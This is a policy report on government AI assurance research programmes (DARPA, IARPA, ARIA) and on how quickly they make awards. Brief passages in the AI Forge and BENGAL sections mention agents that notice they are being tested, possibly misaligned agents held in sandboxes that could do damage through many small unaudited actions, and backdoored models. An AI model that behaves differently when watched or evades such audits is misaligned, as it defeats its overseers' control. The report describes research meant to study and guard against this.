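Almost two years before ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, DARPA invited researchers to design AI systems whose properties would be easier to prove. It has since started programmes to predict what AI models can do, to attack military AI in realistic exercises, and to involve universities in research on controlling AI. IARPA has added a smaller programme on language models.

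| Programme | Agency | Call | Planned length | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR | DARPA | June 2022 | 48 months | Is an AI system easier to check if part of it follows explicit rules? |
| BENGAL | IARPA | October 2023 | Up to 24 months | Can software find a language model's flaws before analysts rely on it? |
| AI Quantified | DARPA | June 2024 | 36 months | Can mathematics predict what a model will be able to do? |
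| SABER | DARPA | March 2025 | Two nine-month exercises | Do attacks on AI work outside the laboratory? |
| CLARA | DARPA | February 2026 | 24 months | Can large systems combine learning and logic and still be provable? |
| AI Forge | DARPA and the National Science Foundation | June 2026 | 12-month projects | How can officials understand, control and protect the newest models? |

### Learning combined with logic

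According to DARPA's 2022 call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, Assured Autonomy had left a problem unsolved. Its monitors could keep a vehicle safe by switching to a backup, but a vehicle whose neural network often failed would keep switching and couldn't finish its mission. Engineers could now find a network's faults more easily, but they could repair them only by retraining the network, which might not work.

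ANSR therefore combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules, equations and small programs that people can read. In the method DARPA sketched, the software adjusts the network to fit the data. It then looks for a combination of known rules that would produce the same data, uses those rules to guide the next adjustment, and repeats this until the rules stop changing. DARPA cited a study in which a system learned to steer using small, readable programs and avoided crashes even in an unfamiliar environment.

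Suppose a drone flies between buildings at up to 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A neural network estimates the distance to the wall ahead from camera images, and a rule tells the drone to brake when the estimate falls to 20 metres. The stopping distance is

speed² / (2 × braking rate) = 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres

so the rule is unsafe, and a program that checks it against this equation will find the fault. An engineer can fix it by changing 20 to 25. If the network made the braking decision itself, nobody would know which of its millions of numbers to change.

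The corrected rule still depends on the network's estimate. An error of 2 metres is harmless, because the wall will be at least 23 metres away when the drone starts to brake. In fog the error might reach 6 metres, which could leave only 19. DARPA asked teams to map such "assured regions" and "regions of no-assurance", and to study how changing the requirements moves the boundary between them. With a speed limit of 12 metres per second, for example, the drone needs only 14.4 metres to stop, so the rule is safe in fog too. But someone still has to show separately that the error never exceeds 6 metres.

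DARPA planned to test ANSR on a drone that surveys a crowded city without human help and works out who is friendly, hostile or neutral. The drone would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can include weapons, and a human would supervise its use. Separate teams were to build the algorithms, analyse their safety, supply the drone and try to disprove the safety claims. Performance was supposed to drop by less than 5% when the scene changed, for example when it contained different kinds of moving objects. In the first phase, teams working on the drone's manoeuvres could assume it saw everything perfectly. Live exercises come in the last phase, which on the original schedule ends around January 2027.

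DARPA also justified ANSR by calling the growth of AI models "not sustainable", because they needed so much computing and data. That forecast now looks wrong. DARPA's other argument, that military systems often have little data and limited access to large computers, is more convincing.

Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) applies a similar idea to systems made of many AI components, such as those that plan military supplies. DARPA's *CLARA* criticises the AI industry for attaching reasoning tools to language models, which it considers a weak form of assurance. CLARA's teams are supposed to build logic into the learning system itself. The programme manager, Benjamin Grosof, gives the example of a rule that forbids a weapon system from attacking a target too close to a school bus.

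Logical reasoning can become impossibly slow when it has to deal with uncertainty. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, gives the example of 600 statements that may each be true or false. A complete description needs a probability for each of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, each group has only 2¹⁰ combinations, so the description needs 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, probabilities.

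The saving is enormous, but the groups have to be independent. Suppose each group describes a supply depot with a 1% chance of closing on a given day. The chance that two particular depots both close is 1 in 10,000 if closures are independent, but 1 in 100 if they happen only when a storm shuts both depots at once. In the second case, a proof that assumed independence would understate the risk a hundredfold.

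In CLARA's 15-month first phase, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. The result must be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing system. In the nine-month second phase, teams must combine at least three kinds. Another group will collect the tools in a shared library, and a validation team will set problems for everyone to solve at hackathons. DARPA (2026) planned to make awards by 16 June and start work on 22 June. It does not appear to have announced the winners, and it is too early for results.

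ARIA's cybersecurity projects use an approach close to the one DARPA criticises, in which the proof checker is separate from the language model. This suits software, because the checker can examine all of the code. It is less useful for the school bus rule, because no proof checker can tell whether the object in a photograph is a bus. CLARA's closer combination of learning and logic might reduce misidentifications, but its proofs would still start from the network's identification of the object.

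### What AI Quantified wants to guarantee

DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) programme seeks mathematics that can turn a model's results on tested inputs into guarantees about untested ones, because almost all AI tests are a poor guide to what a model will do elsewhere. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* points out that a model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when somebody rewords it.

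The call, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), suggests several mathematical tools, including Lipschitz continuity. This limits how fast a model's output can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here, x is a tested input, y is an untested one, and d is the distance between them. The model's output is f, and L is the most that f can change per unit of distance.

For a model that tells tanks from buses, f could be its score for "tank" minus its score for "bus". If f is 0.6 for a test photograph of a tank and L is 2, any picture less than 0.3 away from the photograph changes f by less than 0.6, so the model will still answer "tank". One test is therefore enough to establish the model's answer for every picture within that distance, including adversarial ones.

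A useful value for L is hard to find. A simple method is to multiply together the most that each layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. Suppose the first layer doubles differences in one direction and halves them in another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a difference, so the method gives an L of 4. But the second layer halves whatever the first one doubles, so together they never enlarge a difference, and the true value is 1. Using 4 makes the guaranteed distance a quarter of what the true value would give. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, the method gives an L of more than a million, and the guaranteed distance is practically too small to be useful.

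Language adds another problem, because inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a question, while a complete rewording may preserve it. A guarantee about small changes therefore won't solve the problem DARPA describes unless researchers find a measure of distance between texts that reflects meaning.

The programme has three levels. The first covers guarantees about inputs close to a tested one. The second covers whole classes of problem, such as logical reasoning, and the skills they have in common. At the third, researchers are supposed to say which model design suits a class of problem, in some cases before anyone trains the model. The first 18-month phase covers specific problems and classes, and the second phase covers combinations of classes and the choice of design.

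For specific problems, a team's prediction must fall within 5% of the test result, so if a model scores 80%, the prediction must be between 76% and 84%. This can be easy. If researchers randomly split 10,000 similar questions into two halves, a model's score on one half will usually be within a point or two of its score on the other, so predicting it requires no new mathematics. The target is demanding only when the untested questions differ from the tested ones in some important way. Even then, a method whose predictions are usually close is useful but does not guarantee how a model will perform.

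AIQ has separate teams for mathematics and testing. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) lists an award to SRI International on 15 May 2025. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to test the mathematics teams' theories on large, current models. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces an early workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record exactly what developers claim about a system and under what conditions. The cards should stop people from changing a claim after seeing the results. Kitware reported no scores for the mathematicians' predictions.

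### SABER's exercises

Unlike GARD, the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme tests attacks on military systems, because DARPA doesn't know how well laboratory attacks work in the field. Researchers have usually assumed that an attacker has full access to a model and complete control of its inputs. An enemy would have neither, and would also have to cope with weather, changing light and moving vehicles.

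DARPA said in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that the Pentagon had well-established ways to test cybersecurity but no comparable way to test the security of battlefield AI. SABER is meant to provide one, with a toolkit, a set of procedures and an example for later testers to follow.

Several research teams develop the tools, and another combines them into the toolkit. Other government research projects supply the vehicles. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the researchers' help and measures the damage. Because this team both carries out and judges the attacks, it has some incentive to make them look effective.

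The two exercises each have experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing tools, to give a baseline. In the first exercise, the attackers try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, they try to stop drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance. DARPA scores the attackers on how much they reduce performance, what the attack costs and how long it takes. Including cost and time is sensible, since an attack that needs months of preparation is a much smaller threat to a moving vehicle.

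DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out who may take part. Everyone at the exercises needs at least a Secret clearance, and each team's lead researcher must be an American citizen. Permanent residents can do some of the unclassified work. The lead organisation must be able to store secret data before it receives an award, which rules out many universities and start-ups.

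SABER does not cover generative AI, so it will not test language models. It also does not fund better defences, although the attackers will tell the vehicles' developers what they found. DARPA told bidders that ways to attack an enemy's AI-controlled drones were within the programme's scope, so the toolkit may also become a weapon. Because DARPA must approve any publication, even a successful programme may produce little that outsiders can check.

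### AI Forge

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told DARPA to lead a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness. In response, DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched AI Forge, working with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), promised university researchers access to the leading companies' models and computing power.

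A guide for applicants, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), describes 15 research challenges. DARPA drew on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies for the list, which it plans to revise every six months. One challenge is to explain a model's behaviour automatically without producing fluent but false accounts that make people trust the model too much. Experiments on written explanations have shown this danger since XAI ended. Another challenge is to design tests that still work when an AI agent realises it is being tested.

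In its challenge on sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach, DARPA assumes that the agent may not be trustworthy, citing "internal misalignment" as one reason. Checking every action in advance would be too slow, so DARPA suggests approving only the risky ones beforehand and checking some others later. An agent that manages spare parts might look up stock freely and order a cheap bolt subject to a later audit, but need permission to cancel a shipment. The hard part is deciding which actions are risky, because an agent could do serious damage through many small orders.

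The selection process departs from the usual ARPA method. Universities submit short proposals, and some present them at a pitch day. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's platform, says on its website, *About AI Forge*, that a governing council then picks the winners. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, negotiates the contracts. Having a council choose gives the officials who need the research more say, but it gives DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, less freedom to back an idea that most of the council dislikes.

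AI Forge is much more open than SABER. Project leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents, but other foreign researchers can take part with approval, and teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences. The programme page, *AI Forge*, reports that DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, called the work a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

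### BENGAL and IARPA's present condition

IARPA's Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) programme studies language models that intelligence analysts might use. It is a "seedling", a short project that may lead to a larger programme. Its manager, Tim McKinnon, wanted software that would probe a model for faults much as a virus scanner checks a computer, according to IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023). The faults could be introduced deliberately, as in TrojAI, or arise accidentally during training.

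IARPA's call, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), has four topics: bias, false statements, leaks of sensitive information and unreliable sources. On the second topic, a model that may repeat only what trusted documents say will invent less, but it also can't draw the conclusions that make it valuable to an analyst. If one report says that a ship left port on Monday and another says that the port's only crane broke on Sunday, an analyst would want the model to suggest that the ship may have left without its cargo, though neither report says so. IARPA asked for ways to remove invented claims while keeping such inferences.

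A secret can leak through several facts that are each harmless alone. IARPA therefore wanted methods to estimate, from a user's series of questions, whether the user is trying to extract a secret. It barred researchers from using classified data, so they had to build realistic substitutes.

BENGAL has a 12-month first phase and an optional second phase of the same length. Each team proposes its own tests and targets, and an independent group verifies the results three times in each phase. Separate tests and targets suit a programme with four very different topics, but they will make the teams harder to compare than those in TrojAI, which tested all detectors on the same secret models. According to MeriTalk, Rick Muller, then IARPA's director, said the agency had chosen the teams. IARPA does not appear to have published any results since.

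The agency's parent office has since shrunk considerably. ODNI (2025) announced in August 2025 that it would cut its size by more than 40% by the end of that fiscal year. More than 500 people had already left, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. Bill Pulte, then acting director, completed his fourth round of layoffs in July 2026. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed capping the office, which historically had 1,600 to 2,000 staff, at 650 full-time staff.

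These figures cover the whole office and don't show how many people IARPA has lost. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that neither Pulte nor the White House had publicly detailed the recent cuts. A few departures could badly harm a small agency whose programmes each depend on one manager, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

In April, IARPA (2026) announced five new programmes, all involving AI, to extract information from sources such as satellite images, circuit designs and online videos. Its director, Russell Miller, wants the agency to be the "front door" for the intelligence agencies' technology needs. IARPA did not describe any of the five as research on whether AI itself is reliable. Now that TrojAI has ended, the agency's public assurance work consists mainly of BENGAL and sponsoring AI Forge alongside other government bodies.

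## From announcement to money: how fast awards have been made

In GARD and SABER, DARPA gave teams about eight weeks to write proposals, and teams could then expect to wait about eight months or more before starting work. ARIA's recent timetables allow about two months for the same wait. Almost all of the difference arises after proposals are in, when the agency chooses teams, checks their costs and agrees on terms.

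The delay between an award decision and payment is hardest on small organisations, which can't easily pay researchers while lawyers negotiate the agreement. Payment may not immediately follow signing either, because some agreements only reimburse costs the team has already incurred.

### The agreements DARPA uses

*DARPA Contracting* (Nuckols, 2025), a briefing from the agency's contracts office, sorts DARPA's agreements into four groups. One is the procurement contract, in which the government buys research for its own benefit under the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement. DARPA's contracts repay the performer's costs, so the performer needs an accounting system that government auditors have found free of serious faults. Large defence contractors already have one, but a new company may not.

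Grants and cooperative agreements support work for the public good, and mostly suit universities. They differ mainly in that the agency takes a larger part in the work under a cooperative agreement. The procurement regulations don't apply to either, but DARPA can't use grants or cooperative agreements for many of its programmes because they don't suit work that produces prototypes or involves controlled information. GARD was open to grants, but SABER, which involves secret work on military vehicles, offered only procurement contracts and other transactions.

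An other transaction is a flexible agreement that is also exempt from the procurement regulations. DARPA can pay a fixed price or pay according to the performer's spending, and it usually ties the agreement to milestones. One version requires a prototype, which may be software. Another supports research of wider public benefit, and by default DARPA expects the performer to pay half the cost of that research where practicable.

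Suppose a start-up wants $800,000 to build a tool that tests the cameras on drones. Under a procurement contract, it would need the approved accounting system and would have to justify its costs. Under an other transaction agreement for a prototype, it could agree to deliver four working versions for $200,000 each. Reaching that more flexible agreement could still take time, because the two sides would have to settle what counts as "working".

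After DARPA selects a proposal, its staff ask for evidence of salaries, quotes from suppliers and documents from subcontractors, a step they call fact-finding. Nuckols advised bidders to include all this in the proposal. That would probably shorten the wait, but it means losing bidders have to prepare the paperwork too.

DARPA also tries to reduce or avoid negotiation. It publishes model agreements with its calls and often sets an acceptable range for the performer's fee in advance. For small exploratory awards known as seedlings, its Microsystems Technology Office commits to making the award within 30 days of the proposer receiving the selection letter, provided the proposer accepts a fixed list of conditions.

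Prizes avoid most of this paperwork because the agency pays for a result and doesn't have to examine costs. DARPA paid for most of the AI Cyber Challenge this way. However, a team that relies on prize money has to fund the work itself from other sources.

### ARIA's exemption from procurement rules

ARIA can make grants and loans, invest in companies and pay prizes, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). The Act also exempted ARIA from the regulations that governed purchasing by British public bodies. The Procurement Act 2023 came into force on 24 February 2025, according to the law firm TLT's *When do the UK public procurement rules apply?* It exempts ARIA too, in the same list as MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

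ARIA's exemption from procurement law probably matters less for ordinary research grants than for services, since that law mainly covers purchases. In its 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA (2026) offered the blue teams research grants and the red team a service contract, with payments tied to deliverables. An ordinary public body buying such a service for £2 million to £3 million would normally have to follow statutory procedures, but ARIA could design its own competition and put both kinds of team on one timetable.

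ARIA still verifies applicants' identities, checks for conflicts of interest and reviews national security risks. It saves time by refusing to negotiate its standard funding terms, so an applicant whose university or investors object to a clause has little room to negotiate. The programme director and the team can, however, discuss the tasks, milestones and budget.

### AI Exploration and the three-month target

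DARPA promised much faster awards in July 2018, when it launched AI Exploration, a scheme for short projects to test new ideas. DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018) set a target of starting work within three months of announcing an opportunity. Each award was worth up to $1 million, and researchers had 18 months to find out whether an idea was feasible.

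DARPA did not always measure the time to award from the same starting point. In an October presentation, Highnam (2018), then the agency's deputy director, described the target as less than three months "from proposal to award". If researchers have a month to write their proposals, the July target leaves two months for choosing proposals and signing agreements, while Highnam's leaves three. Either would be fast for a government agency, but both are targets, not actual award times.

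DARPA made AI Exploration faster partly by reducing the number of choices. In *Reduction of Entropy for Probabilistic Organization (REPO)*, one of the scheme's opportunities, all awards were other transactions for prototypes, so DARPA didn't have to decide which type of agreement suited each winner. For GARD, a contracting officer was to choose between several types. DARPA modelled AI Exploration on Disruptioneering, an earlier scheme run by another of its offices. It issued a new version of Disruptioneering in September 2025, again using other transactions for prototypes (DARPA, 2025).

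DARPA's main route for AI assurance was the broad agency announcement, which was slower than the fast scheme. Highnam listed attacks on AI among the subjects for "major programs", which would use these announcements. He described the fast scheme's awards as a way to measure risks before a larger programme began. DARPA announced GARD four months later and used the slower route for it.

### GARD, CAML and TrojAI

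DARPA published the GARD call on 12 February 2019, six days after a briefing for possible bidders. Short summaries were due on 26 February and full proposals on 11 April, 58 days after the call. DARPA told bidders to base their costs on a start date of 1 December, so it expected 234 days to pass between the full proposal deadline and the start of work.

Intelligence Community News did not report the award to Intel and Georgia Tech until 13 April 2020, 368 days after proposals were due. The actual wait was probably shorter, because companies often announce contracts after signing them. Intel's announcement gave no contract date, but it described the first phase of research in the present tense, as if work had begun. A wait of eight months to a year seems likely.

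Part of the delay comes from DARPA building programmes around teams that depend on each other. GARD's defence teams needed the testbed that a separate team was building, and all of them had to be ready for the same reviews. If one team signs in September and another in December, the first either waits or starts without a partner it needs. A funder of unconnected projects can start each one as soon as its agreement is ready.

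Other American programmes took about as long. DARPA announced CAML, its programme on machines that assess their own competence, in January 2019 and awarded contracts between 25 September and 10 October. IARPA briefed possible TrojAI bidders in February 2019 and published the call in May. Research began in 2020, at least seven months after the call.

### Same-day awards, and SABER's 271 days

DARPA can be very fast when the awards are small. At an event in Washington on 5 and 6 December 2024, it heard 77 pitches for projects combining AI and biology and made 42 awards, according to DARPA (2024). The awards were other transactions for research, worth $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000 each and $6.3 million in total. Twenty-nine of the winners had never worked for DARPA before.

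DARPA made these awards on the day of the pitch, but the full process took longer because applicants had already submitted written outlines, which DARPA used to choose the 77 presenters. The projects were also not about AI assurance. Still, the event is good evidence that federal rules allow quick awards of the size a philanthropic funder might give to a small team.

Awards under larger programmes have not become noticeably faster. DARPA published its call for AI Quantified, the programme on predicting what models can do, in June 2024. SRI International received its award about 11 months later, on 15 May 2025.

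DARPA published the call for SABER on 12 March 2025 and gave bidders until 6 May. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract on 1 February 2026, according to the DARPA award notice. That was 271 days after proposals were due and 326 days after the call. Other SABER teams may have signed earlier or later.

Two common causes of delay should not have applied to BAE. The company already had an approved accounting system. DARPA's contracts office had also given blanket approval in 2020 for contracts that repay costs, so officials did not need a separate memo to justify using one. DARPA thought the research was too uncertain for a fixed price.

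SABER's secrecy may have slowed the award, but the evidence is mixed. Bidders needed at least three managers with Secret clearances, and DARPA strongly encouraged them to request a guide to what was classified before writing anything. But DARPA gave winners up to 90 days after the award to get enough of their sites approved for secret work, so the agency did not have to finish every security step before signing.

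DARPA planned to start SABER's first exercise in the programme's fifth month. If February 2026 was the first month, that exercise would have started in June, 15 months after the call, which is a long time for a programme that tests equipment the armed forces expect to use soon.

### ARIA's calls in 2025 and 2026

ARIA's timetables are much shorter. In the preparatory round for its machine-learning grant, ARIA (2025) opened applications on 2 April and closed them on 30 April. It planned to announce decisions on 30 May and sign agreements within another four weeks. ARIA limited proposals to four pages, which saved time for applicants and reviewers. It could ask for so little because it was paying these teams only to write a fuller proposal.

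The round for the £18 million grant itself was slower. ARIA opened it on 25 June 2025 and gave applicants 98 days to write 30 to 50 pages. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, and ideally letters from people they hoped to hire. ARIA scheduled decisions for 17 November in its timetable, but for December elsewhere in the call. With four weeks for signing, the winner would have had an agreement in mid-December at the earliest.

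Each round was reasonably quick, but running one after the other would have taken about eight and a half months, much the same as a DARPA programme. By then Dalrymple had decided that AI progress had overtaken the plan, and ARIA cancelled the grant.

ARIA opened its single-stage 2026 cybersecurity call on 20 May. Proposals were due on 1 July, with a limit of five pages for blue teams and three for the red team. ARIA planned to tell applicants the outcome on 31 July, sign within four weeks and start work on 1 September, 104 days after opening the call. It was funding eight cybersecurity projects by October, which suggests it kept fairly close to the plan but doesn't show when any team signed or was paid.

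ARIA originally intended to review later proposals about once a month. By September it had moved to quarterly batches, according to *ARIA*, a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, a network that publicises funding. Proposals that arrived by 31 October were due a decision on 30 November, and any that arrived after the deadline would go into the next batch.

The change makes the timing of an application more important. If ARIA keeps to the same pattern, a team that applied on 31 October would wait 30 days for an answer, while a team that applied the next day would wait about four months. The programme ends in November 2027. If signing takes four weeks, the first team would have time for about six of the programme's eight-week cycles, and the second for about four.

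Quarterly review lets the programme director compare more proposals at once and see which fit together, and it lets reviewers set aside one month instead of working continuously. ARIA expects to fund only a small number of projects this way and may make no awards in some batches. Innovate UK Business Connect reported that ARIA's Scaling Trust programme now follows the same timetable, so quarterly review appears to be more than a temporary fix for one call.

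### A philanthropic comparison

Philanthropic funders also review applications in batches. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on AI security, has four deadlines a year. According to its *Request for Proposals*, staff review each application, then send strong ones to technical advisers and may ask for a short call. They aim to decide within eight weeks of the deadline.

ARIA currently aims to decide within 30 days, so the public agency would be faster than Foresight if it met its target. Missing a deadline at Foresight also lengthens the wait. Someone who applies on 1 October would wait for the 31 December deadline and then perhaps another eight weeks, nearly five months in all.

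One fund's target for decision time is weak evidence about philanthropy as a whole. Some funds exist to make quick decisions, while Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, runs calls for much larger sums. A target also doesn't show how often a funder meets it. Small funds can fall behind for reasons such as too many applications or advisers who have other jobs.

Donors are more likely to have a speed advantage after the decision to fund. A foundation may still have to check that the recipient is legitimate and the grant is legal, but it doesn't need the approved accounting systems or evidence for every salary that DARPA requires. This could save a week or several months, depending on the funder and the recipient, since a university can take a long time to approve a grant from anyone.

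### The times side by side

The table measures time from the proposal deadline unless it gives another starting point. It uses the date of signing or the start of work in place of the date money arrived. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Round | Time to prepare a bid | Time to decision | Time to signature or start | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, AI Exploration, 2018 | – | – | Within 3 months of the announcement | Target |
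| DARPA, CAML, 2019 | – | – | 8 to 9 months after the announcement | Actual |
| DARPA, GARD, 2019 | 58 days | – | 234 days | Plan; one award reached the press after 368 days |
| IARPA, TrojAI, 2019 | – | – | At least 7 months after the call | Actual |
| DARPA, AI and biology event, 2024 | – | Same day as the pitch | Same day as the pitch | Actual |
| DARPA, AI Quantified (SRI), 2024 | – | – | About 11 months after the call | Actual |
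| ARIA, machine-learning preparation, 2025 | 28 days | 30 days | Up to 58 days | Plan |
| ARIA, machine-learning grant, 2025 | 98 days | 47 days | Up to 75 days | Plan; cancelled |
| DARPA, SABER (BAE Systems), 2025 | 55 days | – | 271 days | Actual |
| ARIA, cybersecurity, first round, 2026 | 42 days | 30 days | Up to 58 days | Plan |
| ARIA, cybersecurity, from September 2026 | 57 days | 30 days | – | Plan |
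| Foresight Institute | Always open | Up to 56 days | – | Target |

The comparison favors ARIA because its figures are planned, while most of DARPA's are actual. But even if ARIA had missed its 2026 signing deadline by six months, it would still have been slightly faster than DARPA was with BAE. Award size doesn't explain the difference either, since BAE's $3.9 million is roughly the size of one blue-team grant.

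### Starting a programme

Quick awards help researchers little if they must first wait for a suitable programme. DARPA planned Explainable AI in 2015, briefed bidders in 2016 and began research in May 2017. The White House gave DARPA its instructions for AI Forge in July 2025, and the call for proposals came 11 months later. DARPA used some of that time to ask companies and defence officials which problems mattered most. A philanthropic grant officer who received a good proposal on the same subject in August 2025 could have funded it without waiting for a list of priorities.

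DARPA's technical offices partly address this problem by keeping general announcements open for ideas outside its current programmes, which they use to fund seedlings. A programme manager can therefore support a promising idea early, but the project will usually be small until the agency approves a full programme.

Creating a new agency takes much longer. The British government set out its plan for what became ARIA in December 2019 and introduced the bill in March 2021. ARIA was legally established in January 2023 and launched Safeguarded AI in April 2024, more than four years after the original plan. Later programmes avoid this delay because the agency already exists.

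Redesigning an existing programme can also take longer than making awards. ARIA stopped the competition for its machine-learning grant in late 2025, published the new plan in May 2026 and scheduled the first cybersecurity projects for September, most of a year after the old plan ended. The awards were supposed to take just over three months.

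## How much risk the agencies accept, and how they stop work

A slow funder can still take more of some kinds of risk than a fast one. The research may fail because the problem is too hard, as when GARD looked for a general defence against adversarial examples and didn't find one. The people or the idea may be unproven, or the subject may get the funder into trouble because voters or politicians find it absurd or threatening. ARPA-style agencies are built to take on hard problems. Philanthropic funders can more easily back newcomers, and they can support an unpopular subject for as long as their donors agree.

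DARPA has funded some strange research. According to the Congressional Research Service, it supported work on spying by telepathy in the 1970s. It also funded a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam, which its director ended before Congress could look into it. Technical failures have done the agency's reputation little harm. Other agencies still copy DARPA, even though a hypersonic vehicle broke up nine minutes into a 30-minute test in 2011 and a rocket-launching contest ended without a winner in 2020.

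An agency takes a greater risk when it funds work on a subject that alarms people. DARPA's Total Information Awareness programme was meant to find terrorists by searching a huge database. Critics called it a threat to Americans' privacy, an objection that better research would not have answered, and in 2003 Congress restricted its funding.

Good results don't always protect an agency from political cuts either. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, has spent more than $4 billion since 2009. Grist, an environmental news site, reported that its projects had attracted more than $20 billion in further funding. This year's White House budget request would still cut the agency's budget by almost half.

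### Eight questions before a programme starts

Every DARPA programme begins with eight questions devised by George Heilmeier, an engineer who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. In slightly different words from DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, they are:

1. What are you trying to do? Explain it without any jargon.
2. How do people do it now, and what are the limits of that?
3. What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
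4. Who would care if you succeeded, and what would change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

A high risk of failure doesn't rule a programme out. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* describes the questions as a way to decide whether the risk is worth taking, and the agency says its managers often reject projects for not being ambitious enough.

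The eighth question probably shapes AI research the most. GARD's rising targets for recovered accuracy answered it clearly. But a researcher who wants two years to work out what it means for an AI system to have a goal can't describe the final test in advance, because a good test is what the research is supposed to produce. Success might change how everybody tests for misalignment. A DARPA manager might find money for a small exploratory award, but would struggle to justify a full programme.

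### How managers choose

The best evidence on whether ARPA managers take risks comes from ARPA-E, which collects outside reviews of every full proposal but lets its managers overrule them. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, each typically marked out of five by three reviewers. For each programme, it compares the funded proposals with the same number of top-ranked ones. One battery programme funded nine of 74 proposals, so any winner ranked outside the top nine was chosen by the manager over a higher-ranked proposal.

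Of the 165 finished projects, 55% had average scores too low to have won by ranking. Choosing at random would have put that figure close to 69%, so managers did pay some attention to the scores. An extra point on the average score was associated with a chance of selection 19 percentage points higher. When two proposals had the same average, managers tended to prefer the one that divided the reviewers. One enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal and one hostile reviewer made little difference, which is the behaviour supporters of the ARPA model hope for.

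The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and commercial interest, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. For publications, the results are consistent with the low-scoring projects doing anywhere from 20 percentage points worse to nine points better. The researchers also could not observe how the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down would have done. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E has funded.

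The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published an evaluation of ARPA-E in August. According to *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), companies that won awards went on to gain more patents and follow-on funding than companies that applied and lost. Part of that gap may exist because managers picked better companies. The evaluation also found that the agency had come to hire more people late in their careers or from national laboratories. Managers' discretion leads to bold choices only if they are willing to take risks, and the evaluation recommended measuring their performance in a way that rewards risk-taking.

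The finding about managers' choices probably applies to DARPA, IARPA and ARIA too, because their managers have similar freedom. The finding about results is harder to apply, because private investment can be evidence of a battery company's success, but a good method for detecting backdoors may never attract any.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argued that the ARPA model suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies where the existing system of companies and funders works badly. AI assurance fitted that description well when GARD and TrojAI began, but it fits less well now that AI companies do much of the research themselves.

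### Reviews, rescues and terminations

Taking risks costs a funder less if it can stop projects early. Suppose an agency starts ten projects at $3 million each, and eight will fail. If it reviews each project after the first $1 million and stops five of the eight, it saves $10 million, enough for three more projects. But if it also stops one of the two that would have worked, it loses half of its successes.

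At DARPA, a manager who thinks an idea isn't working can end the project and move the money elsewhere, if the agency's leaders agree. The end of a phase is a natural time to do this. DARPA doesn't appear to have published how often managers have dropped teams from its AI programmes. The most drastic publicly known cut was the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, which reduced 42 entries to seven.

ARPA-E has been more open. Its managers meet each team every quarter and rate the project green, yellow or red, where red means that the team has missed a critical milestone and may not recover. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which relied on an analysis by Goldstein and Kearney, found that 39% of projects had at least one red quarter. But the agency ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or 6%. (The assessment elsewhere counts only 234 completed projects, which would make the share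 11%.)

Managers evidently much prefer fixing a project to ending it. They added or removed milestones in at least 45% of projects, and on average extended a project by half a year and increased its budget by $0.2 million. After a red quarter, a project had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next one. Some of these improved ratings may overstate the team's progress, because a manager can improve a rating by dropping a milestone that the team has missed. ARPA-E has no automatic rule for ending a project, such as after two red quarters, so a manager can make allowances if the lead researcher falls ill.

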